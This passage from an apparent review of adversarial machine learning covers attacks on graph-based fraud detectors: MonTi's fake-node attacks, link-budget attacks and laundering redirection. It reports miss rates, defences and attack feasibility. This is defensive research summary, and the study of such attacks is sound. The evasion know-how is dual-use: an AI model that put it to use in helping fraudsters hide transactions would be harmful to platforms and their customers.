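The defence is worth using only if attacks are likely enough to justify the extra false alarms. The two-month test period contained about 170,000 transfers, so a detector that wrongly flags 5% of them would produce 8,500 false alarms. The defence would add between about 1,100 and 7,000 more. If each false alarm costs the bank 10 euros to check, the extra cost is between 11,000 and 70,000 euros. For XGBoost, the defence saved about 185,000 euros per black-box attack. On these rough assumptions, it would pay for itself only if the chance of such an attack in any two months were at least 6% at the lower cost, or 38% at the higher one. This estimate leaves out the annoyance to customers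 whose honest payments the bank holds up.

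## Fake accounts and links used against graph-based fraud detectors

The fraud models in the earlier cases score a payment using its own details and one account's history. Fraud detectors increasingly also learn from connections, such as those between accounts that share a device or reviews of the same product. These connections form a graph in which each account, review or insurance claim is a node and each shared attribute is a link. A graph neural network scores a node partly from its neighbours, so a fraudster can change a node's score by changing its neighbours.

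In the simplest version, the network averages a node's risk with that of its neighbours. A fraudulent review with a risk of 0.9 and two neighbours at 0.8 gets an average of 0.83. If the fraudster adds two innocent-looking neighbours at 0.1, the average falls to 0.54. With a decision threshold of 0.6, the unchanged review now passes.

Real models learn how to combine this information. A typical step is:

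h = σ(W₀x + Σᵣ Wᵣx̄ᵣ)

Here x lists the node's own features, x̄ᵣ is the average of its neighbours' features over links of type r, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. Training sets the weights W, which determine how much each type of link matters. Repeating the step brings in information from the neighbours' neighbours, so an added node can affect a fraudulent node without being linked to it directly.

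### Detectors that choose their neighbours

Fraudsters already imitate honest users and connect to them, which researchers call camouflage. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (2020) introduced CARE-GNN, the template for many later detectors that try to resist camouflage. For each type of link, CARE-GNN measures how similar a node's neighbours are to it and averages only the most similar ones. A reinforcement-learning rule adjusts how many it keeps. In the example, CARE-GNN might drop the two neighbours at 0.1, which would return the score to 0.83. An attacker could respond by adding nodes that look similar enough to pass the filter but still lower the score.

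Two later detectors are PC-GNN and GAGA. PC-GNN learns a distance measure for choosing neighbours, and also corrects for the rarity of fraud in training. GAGA sorts neighbours into groups, partly by whether they are labelled fraudulent, labelled honest or unlabelled. If the two neighbours at 0.8 are labelled fraudulent, their group still averages 0.8 after the attack, because the added nodes have no labels and go into a different group.

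Some fraud detectors drop links between dissimilar nodes as suspicious. *CAMERA* (2026) reports that these detectors do well on data from Reddit but poorly on other datasets, such as one from Instagram.

### An attack on behalf of a whole gang

Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) believe their paper, *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, is the first study of attacks on this kind of fraud detector. Their attack, MonTi, adds new nodes with invented features and links, without changing existing ones. An outsider can open an account or post a review, but would need privileged access to edit the platform's records.

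In this evasion attack, the attacker sees the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, so they design the attack against a surrogate model, a basic graph neural network called GCN.

MonTi is an attack designed to hide all of a gang's frauds together. Fake reviews by the same group often share neighbours, and one added node linked to five of them can lower all five scores. Earlier methods usually placed the added nodes one by one and gave each the same number of links. MonTi uses a transformer to generate all the features and links together, so the number of links can vary from node to node. This flexibility adds little. In one test, it raised the share of frauds that CARE-GNN missed from 87.3% to 88.8%.

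Choi and colleagues limited the number of added nodes to a percentage of the gang's frauds and their direct neighbours, with a cap for large gangs. They also limited the number of links. The averages for the three datasets were:

| Dataset | Nodes | Frauds | Frauds per gang in the test | Added nodes | Added links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S, news articles | 16,488 | 3,898 | 12 | 52 | 2,356 |
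| YelpChi, reviews | 45,900 | 6,656 | 5 | 25 | 2,120 |
| LifeIns, medical insurance claims | 122,792 | 1,264 | 6 | 19 | 130 |

The next table shows the share of the gangs' frauds that each detector classified as honest. The middle column gives the best result among four earlier attacks.

| Dataset and detector | No attack | Best earlier attack | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S, CARE-GNN | 48.0% | 60.7% | 88.4% |
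| GossipCop-S, PC-GNN | 55.6% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| GossipCop-S, GAGA | 21.7% | 25.8% | 41.3% |
| YelpChi, CARE-GNN | 29.8% | 34.8% | 55.6% |
| YelpChi, PC-GNN | 59.1% | 63.6% | 94.2% |
| YelpChi, GAGA | 28.0% | 28.8% | 29.6% |
| LifeIns, CARE-GNN | 16.4% | 18.3% | 18.6% |
| LifeIns, PC-GNN | 16.2% | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| LifeIns, GAGA | 15.7% | 23.4% | 27.3% |

The detectors missed many of these frauds even before the attack, so the 94.2% for PC-GNN on YelpChi is an increase of 35 points. MonTi worked much less well on the insurance claims. Choi and colleagues point out that the claims have discrete features, which leave an attacker fewer values to choose from, and that the graph has fewer links.

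GAGA's apparent near-immunity on YelpChi depends on the surrogate model. When the attacker used another copy of GAGA as the surrogate instead of GCN, the miss rate rose to 37.7%. Attacks on CARE-GNN, however, worked better with GCN as the surrogate, making it miss 55.6% of the frauds on YelpChi, compared with 31.9% when the surrogate was another CARE-GNN. One possible reason is that CARE-GNN's filter gives an attacker poor gradients, which makes a simpler model a better surrogate.

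Choi and colleagues also conclude that large gangs are the greatest threat. On GossipCop-S, CARE-GNN's miss rate rose from 48% to 59% for gangs with at most 10 nodes in their neighbourhood, and from 55% to 99% for those with more than 1,000. But the limits allowed the smallest gangs only one added article and the largest at least 50, so the test can't separate the effect of gang size from that of adding more fake articles.

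A platform would probably not notice the attack from its detector's overall accuracy, because CARE-GNN's error rate on all the other articles was 18.7% both before and after the attack.

### When a link or two is enough

MonTi adds about 84 links with each fake review. In *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026) found that far fewer can be enough if the attacker knows the detector and chooses the links well. In their tests, each fraud has a small budget for adding or removing its own links, and different types of link use up different amounts of that budget.

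Suppose a fraud has d neighbours of one type and the attacker adds b more. The average of the neighbours' features then moves this fraction of the way towards the added ones:

b / (d + b)

Fraudulent reviews on YelpChi link to an average of 25 reviews of the same product from the same month, so one added link makes up only about 4% of the average over those neighbours. But 82% of fraudulent reviews have no link to another review by the same user, so a single added link of that type determines the whole average over same-user neighbours.

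The table shows AUC with a budget of 2, enough to add two links of the type that uses the least budget. The card transactions are simulated. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen honest case. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the detector gives nearly every fraud a lower risk score than the honest cases.

| Model | Reviews, no attack | Reviews, attack | Card transactions, no attack | Card transactions, attack |
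|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-GCN, a standard graph network | 0.915 | 0.043 | 0.878 | 0.325 |
| R-GCN with adversarial training | 0.866 | 0.679 | 0.853 | 0.686 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.846 | 0.773 | 0.701 | 0.654 |
| Decision trees with neighbour averages | 0.960 | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.551 |
| Neural network without links | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Decision trees without links | 0.935 | 0.935 | 0.845 | 0.845 |

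CARE-GNN lost much less AUC than the standard graph network, but it was tested against weaker attacks. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim let the attacker try many possible links one at a time against R-GCN and the decision trees. Against CARE-GNN, they used only simpler searches and attacks transferred from other models. Where they used the more thorough search, it typically lowered AUC by another 0.108, which is more than CARE-GNN's entire loss on the reviews.

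The loss is also no larger than the differences between published scores for CARE-GNN when it is not under attack. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim's own version of CARE-GNN scored 0.846 on YelpChi, while *Multi-Scale Adaptive Neighborhood Awareness Transformer For Graph Fraud Detection* (2026) reports 0.772.

Across five real or simulated datasets, the graph models did worse under attack than similar models without links in 58 of 90 comparisons. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim built a method that selects which links a detector uses, and in 82% of cases it selected none. However, the models without links kept their scores because the attacker could change only links. An attacker who changed a fraud's own features could still evade them.

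A less drastic defence is to ignore a type of link for any node with only a few links of that type. This removes the weakness of isolated nodes, unless the attacker can add enough links to pass the minimum. It improved AUC under attack by up to 0.021 on the reviews and 0.061 on the card transactions, but helped with only 2 of the 17 types of link tested.

### Whether a fraudster could afford the added nodes

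The number of fake reviews in the MonTi test seems feasible for an attacker on a review site. A gang with five fake reviews to protect would post about 25 more, for a total of about 30. The 84 links per review are not excessive either, since the average review on YelpChi has about 168. A new review is automatically linked to every review of the same product that has the same star rating or was posted in the same month.

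For the same reason, a real attacker can't pick the links freely, the way MonTi does. Someone who reviews a restaurant to connect with one honest review also gets links to all the suspicious ones from that month. MonTi can also give each of a review's 32 features any value in the range found in the data, without writing a text that would produce those values. This gap between feature space and problem space probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be on a real site. Still, choosing only the links carefully works fairly well in some cases. On GossipCop-S, CARE-GNN missed 78% of the frauds when the added articles had features copied from randomly chosen real ones.

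Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim dealt with part of this problem by also testing changes to a review's user, rating or date and recalculating every resulting link. They report that the results agreed with those of the simpler tests.

The added reviews are also frauds that the platform may catch, but MonTi's miss rates count only the gang's original frauds. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes an attack with a harder goal, placing one new fake account next to an existing one so that both escape detection.

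Unusual links can also reveal fraud. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested ways to spot YelpChi reviews that an attacker had linked to well-connected honest ones. The best method caught 86.5% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, a site with 39,000 honest reviews would still have almost 2,000 false alarms.

Insurance claims are a much less likely target. Hiding about six fraudulent claims would require filing 19 more, each of which needs paperwork and could be investigated, and the attack worked worst on the insurance dataset. The attacker would also need to see the graph, but an insurer's claims and a bank's transfers are private, unlike the reviews on a website.

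In a payment system, opening an account usually requires proof of identity, and each added payment uses real money. The benefit of such checks depends on which links the detector relies on. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim simulated strict verification by making same-user and same-card links too expensive to change, while raising the budget for everything else from 2 to 20. On the reviews, R-GCN's AUC under attack rose from 0.043 to 0.639. On the card transactions, it fell from 0.325 to 0.143 because the attacker could still change links through merchants, locations and payment types. They assumed these costs rather than estimating what fraudsters pay.

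Money launderers may be able to evade detection without creating new accounts. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) simulated criminals who redirect their own illegal transfers to other accounts already involved in laundering, while keeping the amounts, dates and senders the same. This redirection can break up a pattern the detector has learned, such as money that returns to its starting point through five or six accounts.

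The attack lowered the detector's PR-AUC by up to a fifth when the criminals redirected as many as half of their transfers, and by less than 5% when they redirected 5% or fewer. Random redirection did much less damage, so the criminals would need to know which transfers to change. In the test, they knew everything about the detector and could see the whole payment network, which no real launderer could do.

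The data came from IBM's simulator, and the attack assumes that the same attacker can use every account involved in laundering. It also ignores account balances. If a transfer goes to account C instead of account B, B may not have enough money for its next payment, but the simulation still includes that payment.

With adversarial training, the attack did about as much damage as random redirection did to the undefended detector, even when the criminals redirected half of their transfers. When there was no attack, the training changed PR-AUC by at most 1.3 percentage points. It therefore seems to do little harm in ordinary use, unlike the bank-transfer defence tested by Paladini and colleagues, although Heijmans and colleagues did not report false alarms separately.
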